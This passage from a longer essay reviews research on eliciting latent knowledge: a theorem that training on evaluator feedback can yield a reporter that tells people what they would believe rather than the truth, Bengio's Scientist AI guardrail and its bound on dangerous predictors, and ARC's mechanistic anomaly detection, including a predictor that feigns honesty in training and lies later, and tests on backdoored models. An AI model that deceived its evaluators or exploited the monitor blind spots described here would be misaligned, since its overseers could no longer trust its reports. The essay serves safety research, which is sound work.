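Steps 2 to 4 follow from a more general lemma, which applies whenever two goals reward the same behaviour in training and very different behaviour elsewhere, whether or not the questions are about hidden facts. In 2025 Richens and Everitt, with Alexis Bellot, had derived limits on predicting a system's behaviour in new situations from its past behaviour. They assumed that a system's learned goal stays correlated with the intended one when circumstances change. An evaluation simulator may not satisfy this assumption, because the evaluator can be wrong every time in some new situation.

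Software provides a more realistic example than the weather. An engineer labels snippets of code as correct or faulty, and a model is trained to predict the labels. All the labels may be right, because the training set contains only bugs that the engineer can find. In that case, a model that learned to judge code and a model that learned to predict the engineer would both get perfect scores. If somebody then submits code with a flaw too subtle for her to find, the first model would call it faulty and the second would call it correct.

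### Ways around the theorem

Step 5 fails if the evaluator is never wrong. A program that checks a formal mathematical proof line by line is close to this ideal, since a long and baffling proof is no harder for it to judge than a short one. No comparable check exists for whether a diamond is still in a vault. Developers can be fooled less often by observing more, for instance by sending somebody up to the roof, but the theorem still holds if there is even one situation in which they would be fooled.

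The theorem defines a reporter only by its policies in each situation, so it treats two systems that always give the same answers as the same system. In real networks, the internal computations can differ even when the answers match. On a summer day, the honest reporter may work out its answer from the clouds while the simulator uses only the thermometer, and someone who could see this could reward the honest one. The theorem does not cover this kind of feedback, which the paper lists as future work. But anyone who reads the internals is also an evaluator, and if they would misread them in some situations, a version of the same argument applies, with a reporter whose internals only look honest to them. Experiments are needed to find out how well anyone can currently read a network's internals.

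The proof also assumes that training is indifferent between equally successful reporters, meaning that for all the developers know, the algorithm could return either one. The algorithm need not choose at random. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains informally that if nothing favours the truth over what the questioner thinks is true, the AI will choose between them for inscrutable reasons or at random.

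The proof depends heavily on this premise. If training may return any reporter that gets full marks, it remains only to prove that the simulator gets full marks. Someone who believes that neural networks tend to learn the honest solution can coherently reject the premise and accept the rest of the proof, but that belief needs support. In some of the Alignment Research Center's counterexamples, a preference for simple solutions favours the wrong reporter. The theorem does not settle which solution training tends to find, but it rules out relying on good feedback without an account of why training would prefer the honest one.

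The theorem also rules out only a guarantee of honesty. It shows that training may return the simulator, but it doesn't establish how often, which could be once in a million runs or almost every time. The owner of a vault might accept a very small chance. That chance is hard to estimate, because fresh test cases of the same kind as the training cases can't distinguish two reporters that agree on all such cases.

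Developers could create cases that do separate them by training with the thermometer in summer, then testing in winter with a colleague outside who can see the sun. If 200 independently trained reporters all told the truth on those days, the developers could be 95% confident that this method produces a thermometer-simulator less than 1.5% of the time. This would be useful evidence about what training produces when an evaluator has a blind spot that someone else doesn't share. To apply it to blind spots that everyone shares, they would have to assume that training produces the same results there.

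### Does it cover the Scientist AI?

The paper that proves the theorem says it also covers systems that are not agents in any richer sense, including the Scientist AI. The paper is right that a system isn't exempt merely because it is a predictor. The simulator in the proof fits its training data without any desire to deceive, and so would a classifier that had learned to predict the engineer's labels.

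The definition of honesty must first be adapted, because it concerns a single best guess and a guardrail needs a probability. A system that estimates a 0.1% chance of disaster and one that estimates 40% would both honestly answer "no disaster", but a guardrail with a 5% limit should block the action in the second case. The researchers chose best guesses because current chatbots mostly make plain assertions, and they accept that other kinds of question need an adapted definition. The argument still holds for probabilities. Developers can use a scoring rule that gives a forecaster its best expected score for reporting its actual estimate, such as a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. If they score forecasts against an evaluator's verdict, the best forecast is the probability that the evaluator will say "disaster". This equals the probability of a disaster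 in training, but not in cases where the evaluator can be fooled.

The Scientist AI's training may not meet the theorem's premises. It learns from fixed records, so no evaluator marks its answers about hidden facts. Bengio and colleagues also require a loss that is zero only for the exact posterior, so if two predictors answer any question differently, at most one of them can reach zero. Training that reached zero loss would therefore distinguish between them, and the theorem would not apply.

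But such a loss is so far only a requirement, and training stops before the loss reaches zero. Suppose the loss is the average squared error, and one training question in 10,000 concerns a swap that would fool any observer. The honest answer to these questions is a 98% risk, but the simulator gives 0.2%. This adds about 0.0001 to the average loss, which could easily be lost among a large network's ordinary errors. Bengio and colleagues require training to give questions about harm a non-negligible weight, which would help. Even so, nobody could calculate the penalty directly, because that would require the exact posterior.

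The hidden statements could also take on the wrong meaning, with "the diamond is on the pedestal" standing for what a well-informed observer would conclude. An ideal Bayesian predictor would not have to choose between this observer reading and the intended one, as the training strategy in the theorem does. It would average over both. If the observer reading had a probability of 30%, the estimated risk of the swap would be

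0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.002 = 0.687

and a guard with a 5% limit would stop it. The observer reading would need a probability above 95% before the guard let the swap through.

This is an advantage over choosing a single reporter, but it is easily lost. Where the records fit both readings equally well, their relative probabilities depend only on the prior. If the intended reading took five more bits to describe than the observer reading, its prior would be 32 times smaller, giving it a probability of about 3%. The estimated risk would fall to 3.2%, and the guard would allow the swap.

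Records that fit one reading better than the other would change these odds. Archives describe many frauds that fooled everybody at the time and were exposed later. A reading based on what observers would conclude after a thorough investigation explains those cases well, while one based on what they concluded at the time explains them badly. The first reading still goes wrong where no investigation would find the truth, but only there. Bengio and colleagues in effect reject the premise of indifference, because they expect the intended meaning to give the shortest account of the evidence. The theorem neither supports nor refutes that expectation.

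The two sides also measure honesty differently. The theorem compares an answer with what the system believes, whereas Bengio and colleagues compare it with the posterior. They acknowledge that their predictor might "know" things in its hidden layers that its answers don't reveal. This need not violate their standard of caution, which forbids confidence that the posterior doesn't support. With a tolerance of 10%, for example, the predictor can't answer below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. A network that had worked out the swap in its hidden layers but answered 40% would meet this standard, and its answer would be good enough for a guard with a 5% limit.

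Bengio and colleagues prove that, as training continues, violations become vanishingly rare among the questions that come up in use. Their proof assumes that the predictor's answers to those questions converge to the posterior. An evaluation simulator's answers would not converge to the posterior wherever the evaluator was fooled, so the assumption already rules out simulators on all but a vanishing share of the questions.

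## The case for a safe guardrail without full elicitation

Bengio argues that a guardrail does not need a full solution to ELK, which he does not claim to have. In his view, a predictor can be safe even if some of its knowledge is never elicited, provided that it is not confidently wrong about harm. In 2026 he and his colleagues supported this with a theorem about how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor.

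### Withheld knowledge and confident errors

In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) treats the predictor as a classifier with three answers: "true" for a probability close to 1, "false" for one close to 0, and "unknown" for anything in between. Developers train it on statements whose truth they are sure of, such as proven theorems. It should learn to recognise what follows from its data, but it may learn to recognise only what people could have worked out. It would then answer "unknown" to some questions it could have settled. Bengio considers this the worst possible outcome, given enough data and computing power, because the answers "true" and "false" would still be reliable.

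Whether an action will cause harm is rarely certain in advance, so the proposal has the predictor judge a statement about probability instead, such as "the posterior probability of theft is below 0.1%". Given the prior and the data, that statement is either true or false, even if nobody has the computing power to find out which. The guard allows an action only if the predictor is confident that the statement is true. If the predictor has detected a theft but answers "unknown", the guard still blocks the plan. Withheld knowledge makes the guard less useful, because the guard also blocks harmless plans, but it doesn't make the guard less safe.

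This reasoning suits mathematics, where people who fail to find a proof usually know that they have failed, so a predictor that imitates them will answer "unknown" too often. But people who look at a perfect fake believe that the diamond is there, so a human simulator would confidently put the risk below 0.1%. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that correct feedback on answers cannot rule out such a reporter, so Bengio needs another reason to trust confident answers.

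His reason is that the predictor is trained to match the exact posterior, which takes account of everything that follows from the data. If a network has correctly worked out from its data that a plan will swap the diamond, the posterior probability of losing the diamond is high, and a reported risk of 0.1% is an error. So the predictor need not reveal everything it knows, as long as its estimates of harm are close to the posterior.

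### Beliefs that words can express

When a belief can be put into words, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking about it directly, without attributing the claim to anyone, and checking the answer against the latent statements that the Explainer proposes.

Suppose the agent submits a plan, and the Explainer proposes the statement "this plan makes the camera replay old footage". The predictor gives it a probability of 90%. It puts the chance of theft at 80% if the statement is true and at 0.1% if it is false. Together these answers imply a risk of

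0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.7201

or 72%. If the predictor also says directly that the risk is 0.2%, it contradicts itself, and training penalises such contradictions. It could make 0.2% consistent by cutting the probability of a replay from 90% to about 0.1%, but that would clash with its answers about the plan's commands and the camera's software. Bengio and colleagues conclude that a false all-clear cannot be plausible at every step and harmful in its conclusion without paying a price in training.

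However, a penalty on contradictions does not catch a false story that is consistent. Somebody fooled by the footage also believes that the camera is live and that no one has entered the room, and these beliefs do not contradict each other. A predictor that answers in a single pass, without the Explainer, gives no reasons that could be checked.

Bengio and colleagues accept that this solves only part of ELK, because a network may hold information that it cannot express in words. They worry that part of the network could pursue its own goal, give coherent explanations, and distort only the answers that safety depends on. They argue that such a goal would either show up in the explanations or require a sustained pattern of errors about harm. Their theorem is meant to show that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with this pattern, and they conclude that safety does not require a full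 solution to ELK.

### What the theorem bounds

The same training procedure can produce many different predictors, because the network starts from random settings and usually sees the data in random order. The theorem (5.26 in the paper) bounds the probability that the procedure produces a dangerous one.

A predictor is dangerous if running the guarded system for its whole deployment raises the log-odds of the harm event by more than A_safe, compared with having the system withhold everything. The designers choose the threshold A_safe, and the exact posterior gives the probability of harm in each case. Suppose A_safe is 1 and the probability of harm is 0.1% if the system withholds everything. A predictor is dangerous if running the system raises that probability to 1%, which adds 2.3 to the log-odds, but not if it raises it to 0.2%, which adds 0.69.

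A_safe covers the whole deployment because the guardrail's threshold, α, applies only to single releases. If α is 0.01, a thousand releases could each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.009. If these increases added up, the total would be 9, making the odds of harm about 8,100 times higher. This could happen even if the guard used the exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues therefore need a further assumption, guardrail adequacy, that a guard using the exact posterior would stay within A_safe over the whole deployment. They say that developers must check or assume this for each system.

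The theorem groups predictors into loss bands. All the predictors in a band have nearly the same loss, so they are about equally far from the posterior overall, though they may make very different mistakes. Two quantities then describe how common the dangerous ones are:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks are random and untrained.
- C_bad is the limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction, in any band and at any step.

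The theorem states that, at every training step t,

P_t(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

where P_t is the probability after t steps. The proof begins by splitting the probability up by band:

P_t(dangerous) = Σ P_t(dangerous | band) × P_t(band)

By the definition of C_bad, the fraction of dangerous predictors in a band after t steps is at most C_bad times the fraction before training, which is at most R_shell. So each term in the sum is at most C_bad × R_shell × P_t(band). The band probabilities add up to one, so the whole sum is at most C_bad × R_shell.

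Suppose four in a million untrained predictors are dangerous in the worst band, and training multiplies the fraction in any band by at most 50. The chance of getting a dangerous predictor is then at most 0.0002, or one in 5,000. If training could multiply the fraction by a million, the bound would be 4, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

The proof is correct but uses only simple algebra, and the theorem is reassuring only if both quantities are small. The objection that *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* raises against the 2024 bounds also applies to C_bad. A developer who could show that training does not favour dangerous predictors would already have completed much of the safety argument.

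Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because, under consequence-invariance, training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. Adding random noise during training might weaken such accidental preferences, but the paper leaves this to future study.

For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, an appendix gives a simpler result that does not depend on C_bad. As the predictor's answers approach the posterior, the risk from deploying the predictor approaches that of a guard using the exact posterior, which guardrail adequacy keeps within A_safe. However, this result describes only the limit of unlimited training, which no real predictor reaches.

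### Ten thousand missed warnings

The argument that R_shell is small depends on the idea that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio's talk illustrates this with the board game Go. If one move in a hundred is good enough and a player needs a hundred good moves, random play wins with a probability of 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. He says in an interview with the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours that the guarantee protects against anything that a randomly initialised network could achieve only by incredible luck.

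The 2026 paper applies the idea to its example of a guard on a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to many users, the chatbot would have to make each of them more vulnerable over a long series of conversations, and the guard would have to pass the dangerous replies. Take 100 users with 100 critical turns each, and suppose that 1% of the predictors in a loss band would miss the danger on any given turn. If the errors were independent, the fraction that missed it on all 10,000 turns would be

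0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰

Bengio and colleagues call this only an illustration. The 1% is invented, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, because R_shell is the actual fraction of predictors with the whole harmful pattern.

An appendix supports the same intuition with geometry. A predictor's errors can be represented as a vector with one coordinate per question. Predictors with the same loss have vectors of roughly the same length, pointing in different directions. If the directions are completely random, and 10,000 out of a million questions matter for the harm, those 10,000 account for 1% of a vector's squared length on average. By the paper's formula, the chance that they account for 10% or more is below 10⁻³¹⁰⁰⁰.

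A real network's errors don't point in random directions, though. It answers similar questions with the same internal machinery, so a fault in that machinery affects many answers at once, just as a mistake in an answer key causes an examiner to mark the same question wrongly on every paper.

### One cause for every error

R_shell is smaller when the harm requires more independent errors. Bengio and colleagues call the number of these errors the harm-coordination dimension, which is 10,000 in the chatbot calculation. If a single misunderstanding produced every error, the dimension would be 1, and the same calculation would give 1% instead of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Five independent misunderstandings would give one in ten billion. Adding users or turns does not lower R_shell if the same misunderstanding causes the errors there too.

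The simplest shared cause is a network that has not learned anything. The paper suggests starting the network with answers near 50%, and its rule uses the difference between two answers. If the network puts the risk at 50% whether or not the chatbot's reply goes out, the log-odds do not rise, so with α = 1 the guard passes every reply. Starting near 50% would be cautious if the guard used a low absolute limit, because it would then block everything. Under the paper's rule, if the chatbot is harmful when unguarded, almost every untrained predictor of this kind is dangerous, so R_shell is close to 1 and the bound is useless.

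This problem looks fixable. Nobody would deploy an untrained guard, and the appendix has a sharper version of the theorem that sums the risk from each loss band instead of applying the worst band's risk to all of them. Late in training, a predictor is very unlikely to be in the high-loss bands where untrained predictors are found, so those bands add little to the total.

A human simulator is harder to dismiss, because its loss can be low. Suppose the chatbot weakens its users in a way that no clinician would recognise from the transcripts. A predictor that answers as a clinician would misses the harm every time. It can make all 10,000 errors without a plan or a goal, because they follow from a single mistake. It has linked the words "this reply is harming the user" to what a clinician would say about the reply, instead of to whether the reply is harmful.

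The theorem counts this predictor as dangerous rather than excluding it, which makes R_shell larger. Bengio and colleagues discuss the possibility that statements acquire the wrong meaning in a way that systematically favours harm. They argue that such predictors must be rare within their loss bands, partly because a wrong meaning would be hard to fit to all the evidence, and partly because training never rewards a predictor for causing harm.

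Consequence-invariance doesn't steer training away from a predictor that repeats clinicians' mistakes, because those mistakes don't come from a goal about what happens to the users. Training might even favour such a predictor, because people wrote most of the records and it fits them well. Bengio and colleagues warn that their estimate of rarity can break down if the harmful errors lie in directions that barely change the loss. A human simulator's errors may well do so, because they occur only in cases that fool people.

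The separate assumption that the predictor's statements keep their intended meaning would exclude the human simulator. If that assumption fails, the theorem gives no independent reason to think that human simulators are rare. Bengio and colleagues present accuracy and safety as independent arguments, but the safety argument depends on the accuracy argument to rule out human simulators.

When an audience member at his 2025 talk asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named the possibility that the meanings of latent variables drift. He said he had arguments against it but couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested testing whether the statements mean what they would mean to an ordinary language model. Such a test could catch a bizarre drift, but a predictor that had confused truth with human opinion might pass, because an ordinary language model has learned what people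 say.

### A test that could refute the claim

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute R_shell or C_bad in practice, but they describe experiments that could prove them wrong. Developers would train many predictors from independent random starts and sort them by loss. Red teams (people who try to make a system fail) or automated searches could then look for dangerous predictors within narrow bands of loss, especially the bands where training tends to end up. If they found many, the claim that such predictors are rare would be false.

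Finding no dangerous predictors would prove much less. If a thousand independently trained predictors all turned out to be safe, developers could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of such predictors are dangerous. That bound is far above 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, and a thousand full-scale training runs would be extremely expensive.

Trained predictors also reveal only the combined effect of R_shell and C_bad. Untrained ones would isolate R_shell, but almost all of them predict badly. R_shell matters most among random networks that predict as well as a trained one, and these are too rare to find by drawing at random. Bengio and colleagues suggest that sampling methods from statistical physics may help to explore networks with such low loss. To test C_bad, they would compare predictors with the same loss and check whether anything the training algorithm responds to, such as the direction in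 which the loss falls fastest, predicts which of them are dangerous. If it does, training may be selecting the dangerous ones.

All these tests require somebody to recognise a dangerous predictor, and the definition relies on the exact posterior, which nobody can calculate. In practice, testers would look for harms that they understand but the predictor misses. A human simulator misses the harms that people don't understand, so it could pass every test.

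### What the argument leaves out

The argument from many coordinated errors does not cover a disaster that takes only one wrong approval, such as the vault's owner losing his diamond after a wrong verdict on a single plan. Bengio and colleagues also include harms that need only a few very large errors, and reporting a 0.2% risk when the posterior is 98% is a large error. But the chatbot calculation doesn't estimate how rare such errors are, and a human simulator can make one as easily as a small error.

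The theorem also does not cover scattered accidental errors, or dangers to which the posterior assigns low probability. The predictor is trained to match the posterior, and its safety is measured against the same posterior. So if nothing in the data suggests that a certain style of conversation harms people, a predictor that lets the chatbot use that style counts as safe, even if the style harms many users.

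The theorem also doesn't cover misuse. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that somebody could remove the guardrail, and that he now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control. The paper also sets aside questions designed to trick the predictor, data chosen to bias the posterior, and interactions between predictors.

Designers cannot avoid these limits by setting the threshold A_safe very low. A lower threshold reduces the risk from any predictor that passes, but more predictors then count as dangerous, so R_shell may rise and the bound may weaken.

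The post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as agentic AI, and that Bengio's method for building one falls short in both practice and theory. The theorem answers the first objection only if its two quantities are small. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours in April 2026, reports that critics also question how solid the approach would be in practice and fear it will arrive too late to matter.

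Because time is short, Bengio proposes starting with rougher systems. He thinks the theorem probably won't apply to the first versions, because they won't meet all of its conditions, but that they will probably be fine as guardrails and better than today's monitors. He may be right, but developers would have to show this by testing the guardrails, since the theorem would not cover them.

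## Detecting answers that arise for an unusual reason

In the methods so far, people ask the predictor about harm and then have to decide whether to believe its answer. After the 2021 report, ARC turned to mechanistic anomaly detection, which does not need an answer. This method starts from a forecast in which the diamond looks safe and checks whether the causes that produced it inside the predictor are the same ones that operate in cases people trust. If they differ, the guard treats the action as suspect, even if nobody can work out what the new causes are.

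### The normal reason for a diamond on screen

Paul Christiano described the approach in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022). People first collect trusted cases, in which the predicted footage shows the diamond and they are confident it really stayed in the vault.

Next, ARC needs to explain a very specific pattern in the predictor's forecasts for those cases. Millions of pixels add up to a diamond, different cameras show it from consistent angles, and it hardly changes from frame to frame. ARC wants an explanation that starts from the finished network's weights and its inputs and accounts for the pattern without mentioning training. This rules out the explanation that the predictor makes these forecasts because training rewarded accuracy. For a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that the diamond's atoms keep their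 arrangement, so they reflect light in the same way from one frame to the next.

Then the agent proposes a new action, and the predicted footage again shows a diamond. The guard checks whether the explanation from the trusted cases also applies to this one.

Suppose the action makes the camera replay an hour-old recording while a thief takes the diamond. The predicted pixels now depend on a stored file instead of light from the diamond. The old explanation no longer applies, so the guard stops the action. Nobody had to label a replay beforehand or know that such a trick was possible.

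The same reasoning applies to a thief who swaps the diamond for a fake between two camera frames. The picture stays the same because he studied the original and built something that reflects light in the same way. Christiano even considers a replica that matches the diamond down to the position of every atom. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances cannot dislodge them. Here the disturbance was enormous, and somebody engineered it to leave the same arrangement behind, so the normal explanation fails again.

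The anomaly lies in how the predictor processes a case. An odd-looking input, such as the vault during a power cut, may involve only familiar mechanisms, while an ordinary-looking plan may trigger a new one. Christiano hopes that detecting such anomalies would also expose a predictor with a hidden goal. Such a predictor might forecast honestly during training to survive, while planning to lie later. During training, its forecasts vary with its beliefs about the world, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. Once it starts lying, they vary with whatever is useful to say. Both kinds of forecast use the same parts of the network, but a good detector might tell them apart.

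All this depends on explaining networks. ARC does not expect to prove that a large network's weights produce a stable diamond, so it needs a kind of explanation weaker than a proof.

### Estimates that presume independence

ARC's candidate is the heuristic argument, which *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) tried to formalise. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) summarises the basic rule as presuming that two expressions are independent unless there is an argument to the contrary. Mathematicians already reason like this. For example, treating primes as if they were distributed independently suggests that infinitely many pairs of them differ by two, although nobody has proved it.

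Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 90% of the trusted cases the predictor forecasts a diamond on the vault's camera, and in 90% it forecasts the right weight on the scale under the pedestal. In the other 10%, the owner has taken the diamond away for cleaning. If the two readings were independent, both would be normal in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of cases. But the predictor forecasts two normal readings in 90% of cases.

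Let X be 1 when the camera reading is normal and 0 when it is not, and let Y be the same for the scale. Then

average of XY = (average of X) × (average of Y) + covariance of X and Y

The presumption of independence sets the covariance to zero, so the estimate is 0.09 too low. Somebody then finds that both readings depend on a single variable inside the predictor, which records whether the diamond is on the pedestal. That variable is 1 in 90% of cases, so it contributes a covariance of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, and the estimate rises to the correct 90%. This argument explains the agreement between the sensors in the sense that it accounts for everything the presumption of independence missed. Unlike a proof, it can still be revised if somebody finds another correlation.

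A real network has too many quantities to treat one pair at a time. ARC's main technique, cumulant propagation, estimates the distribution of each layer's values from that of the layer before. It describes a distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how far the values depart from a bell-shaped distribution, including relationships among three or more values. The method tracks cumulants up to a chosen order and largely ignores the rest.

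### Tampering among the trusted cases

Some of the trusted cases may have problems that people missed. If the camera replayed old footage in a few of them, a complete explanation of the forecasts would include replays among the normal causes, so the method would not flag a new replay.

Christiano's reply is a rule that works without knowing which causes are bad. Suppose an explanation finds four ways for the diamond to appear safe:

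| Cause | Share of trusted cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to take it | 70% |
| A locked door turns a burglar away | 25% |
| A watchman stops a burglar | 4.99% |
| The camera replays old footage | 0.01% |

The designers choose a number ε, say 0.1%, that they are confident is larger than the combined share of cases with bad causes. Any group of causes that accounts for at least 99.9% of cases could then be the complete set of good ones. In this example, only replays are rare enough to leave out. If a new forecast comes from a replay, the group without replays does not cover it, so the guard flags the action. A forecast in which the watchman stops a burglar passes, because every group that meets the threshold includes the watchman. The guardrail that uses the most pessimistic plausible theory is similarly cautious.

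With ε at 0.005%, no permitted group could leave out the replay, so the guard would let it through. With ε at 5%, the watchman would look suspicious too. Good causes that are rare can also trigger false alarms. Christiano mentions an extreme case in which a billion kinds of object permanence contribute equally and ε is one in a billion, so any of them could be mistaken for tampering. He considers such false alarms manageable because developers can clean the data until a smaller ε is safe, or have the AI choose plans whose causes are distributed as they are in the trusted cases.

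The rule also needs the explanation to split into parts, like the terms of a sum. If a group of these parts could leave out individual cases, some permitted group would always leave out the new case, and the guard would flag everything.

Choosing ε is the harder problem, because people have to put an upper bound on how often they were fooled. They can do this with some confidence for a vault run by an AI too weak to tamper cleverly, but it is much harder for records of the outside world.

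### A clever defence looks unusual too

Suppose nobody tried to rob the vault in any of the trusted cases, and the agent now proposes to trap a burglar between two doors. The diamond would be safe, but for a reason that was absent from the trusted cases. A detector sensitive enough to notice a replayed recording may also flag the trap. Vaniver, commenting on Christiano's Alignment Forum post, thought the typical important case is more like this one, where people want something done for unusual reasons.

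Christiano accepts that this is a severe problem, but points out that an agent limited to familiar mechanisms could still do a lot. It might keep burglars away by means no human understands, as long as the diamond appears on camera because it is there. In some applications, flagging the unusual case for people to examine may also be enough. That helps the vault's owner less, because he built the guard to deal with plans he can't judge himself.

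The most promising reply relies on having two sensors, a camera and a scale. In the trusted cases, both readings are normal because the diamond is on its pedestal, so their causes, traced backwards, first meet at the diamond. The same is true when the trap works. When a thief fakes both readings, the causes run from the thief to each sensor without passing through the diamond.

So the detector should look for the cause of the agreement between the sensors. In the example above, the diamond's presence produces the covariance of 0.09, and any explanation of the trusted cases must include that link. The explanation must also account for each of the two new readings separately. For the trap, it can do this only by including the link from the trap to the diamond's safety, and the agreement then follows from the diamond's presence, as in the trusted cases. For the double fake, it can account for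 each false reading without explaining why they agree, so the guard flags the fake and lets the trap through.

This works only if the sensors are separate enough. If one computer processed both readings, their nearest common cause would be inside the computer, and a thief who altered its data could go undetected. Christiano thought the idea was plausible for simple explanations, but he set it aside until ARC had worked out what an explanation is.

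### Tests on language models

In 2022 Christiano also suggested experiments that researchers could run before the theory was finished. They could plant a backdoor by training a model to behave normally except when a secret trigger appears. The detector would get a set of clean inputs and then have to identify a triggered one. He also wanted tests in which one behaviour has two natural causes. For example, a language model might write a story in which a character answers a question wrongly because the model lacks the answer, or it might write the same text because it predicts that the character wouldn't know it.

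Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many kinds of detector on models that had learned to answer wrongly in certain contexts. They trained each detector on a model's internal features in a trusted environment, then had it flag test cases that differed substantially from the trusted ones. Some detectors separated the two kinds of case well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such techniques may be good enough when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better ways of evaluating them. Guarding against catastrophes is a very high-stakes use, so it probably needs both.

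These detectors measure how far a case is from the trusted ones, without using an explanation of how the model produced its output. Their failures are therefore weak evidence against ARC's full method, which nobody has built.

### Competing with sampling

Since 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has concentrated on the explanations themselves, and it judges them by whether they help to estimate what a network will do. The usual way to estimate this is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results, which is called sampling. Sampling works badly for rare events. Eric Neyman's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling would need roughly 10¹⁸ runs to estimate it. Someone who understood this structure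 could estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them.

ARC's general conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for every type of network, some method can use the weights and an explanation of the network's structure to estimate the average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same computing time. The explanation is for an algorithm to use, so it may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people.

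The method must also be "mechanistic", a word the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not managed to define formally. Roughly, a mechanistic method never relies on unexamined inputs resembling examined ones. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by ARC researcher Mike Winer, illustrates this with the fraction of numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose somebody checks 1,000 of these numbers and finds 520 that do. Sampling would give an estimate of 52%. A mechanistic estimate starts from the presumption that half of all numbers do and that one number's result is no evidence about another's, so the 20 cases beyond the expected 500 raise it only to 50.000002%.

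Ignoring the evidence like this makes more sense for a network that may have learned to behave well on the inputs people test than for an opinion poll, where it would be foolish. If the true figure were 52%, the mechanistic estimate would be badly wrong, but ARC thinks there would then be a reason for the 52%, which an explanation could supply.

ARC has made the most progress on untrained networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies cumulant propagation to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the simplest kind of layered network, to estimate their average output over random inputs without running them. The paper proves that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently demanding accuracy target, the method's computing time grows more slowly than that of sampling, by a factor equal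 to the network's width. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions (the rules that turn a unit's input into its output), though the experiments used standard ones.

In networks 256 units wide with two hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the factor was between 10 and 100. With eight, the versions that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. The method also often takes longer to run than sampling, because ARC has not seriously tried to optimise it for real hardware.

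The results for rare events are more relevant to a guard. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the four-layer networks so that the output was 1 if a value exceeded a high threshold and 0 otherwise. They gave their method about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples takes. For events that occur about once in 570,000 samples, the method's typical error was still below 30% of the true probability, while sampling did worse than guessing a probability of zero.

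A public contest that ARC runs with the company AIcrowd has confirmed that depth remains a weakness. Entrants get the weights of random networks and a fixed computing budget, and may use any method to estimate the average activations in the last layer. The networks in the first phase were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best entries tended to be variations on sampling. The organisers have since made the networks wider and shallower, partly to give methods like ARC's a better chance. The second phase closes on 17 October 2026.

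### From random to trained networks

A guard would have to explain a trained predictor, and results for trained networks are limited. In a random network, relationships among many units at once are usually small enough to ignore. Training can make a few of them important, and the current method would miss those. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the explanation after each step of training, which the paper predicts will be much harder. In 2025, Neyman reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training adjusts only the weights after that layer.

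Earlier experiments on small language models, with one to four layers, were less encouraging. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton reported that methods using the models' internals beat plain sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs, but more sophisticated methods that used only inputs and outputs beat both.

ARC wants to follow training as it happens because a finished network might be impossible to explain. Most cryptographers believe that anyone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no one can learn more from its code than from its outputs. If a network's weights were like that, no one could explain them by inspecting them after training, but someone who had watched training could have recorded each piece of structure as it appeared. Winer admits that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of identifying structure and using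 it in an estimate, and writes that continued failure to find good examples would be "a huge red flag".

It is a conjecture that surprising behaviour always has an explanation. ARC has stated a formal version for computation, and *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes studying it in a class of wide networks with nearly independent outputs. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says good explanations very likely exist, but he gives less than even odds that finding one is not much harder than training the network. Nobody can yet use such an explanation to predict how often a model like GPT-5.6 will solve simple maths problems, although we can find out immediately by running the model.

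Anomaly detection has become a minor part of ARC's programme. In 2025 Neyman still outlined a use for it, in which a monitor would look for catastrophic outputs, ARC would explain why it normally finds none, and training would then reward a model only when the monitor found nothing *for the usual reason*. In 2026 Winer listed anomaly detection as an optional ingredient and said it had mostly been set aside for now. He said that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he couldn't begin to spell out how it would work, though many of his colleagues remained optimistic. Christiano still thinks explanations could help to define a model's goal in terms of the causes behind observations, but he considers finding explanations to be the bottleneck. He sees a significant chance that, if ARC's approach is going to fail, ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

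## Experiments on extracting what models know

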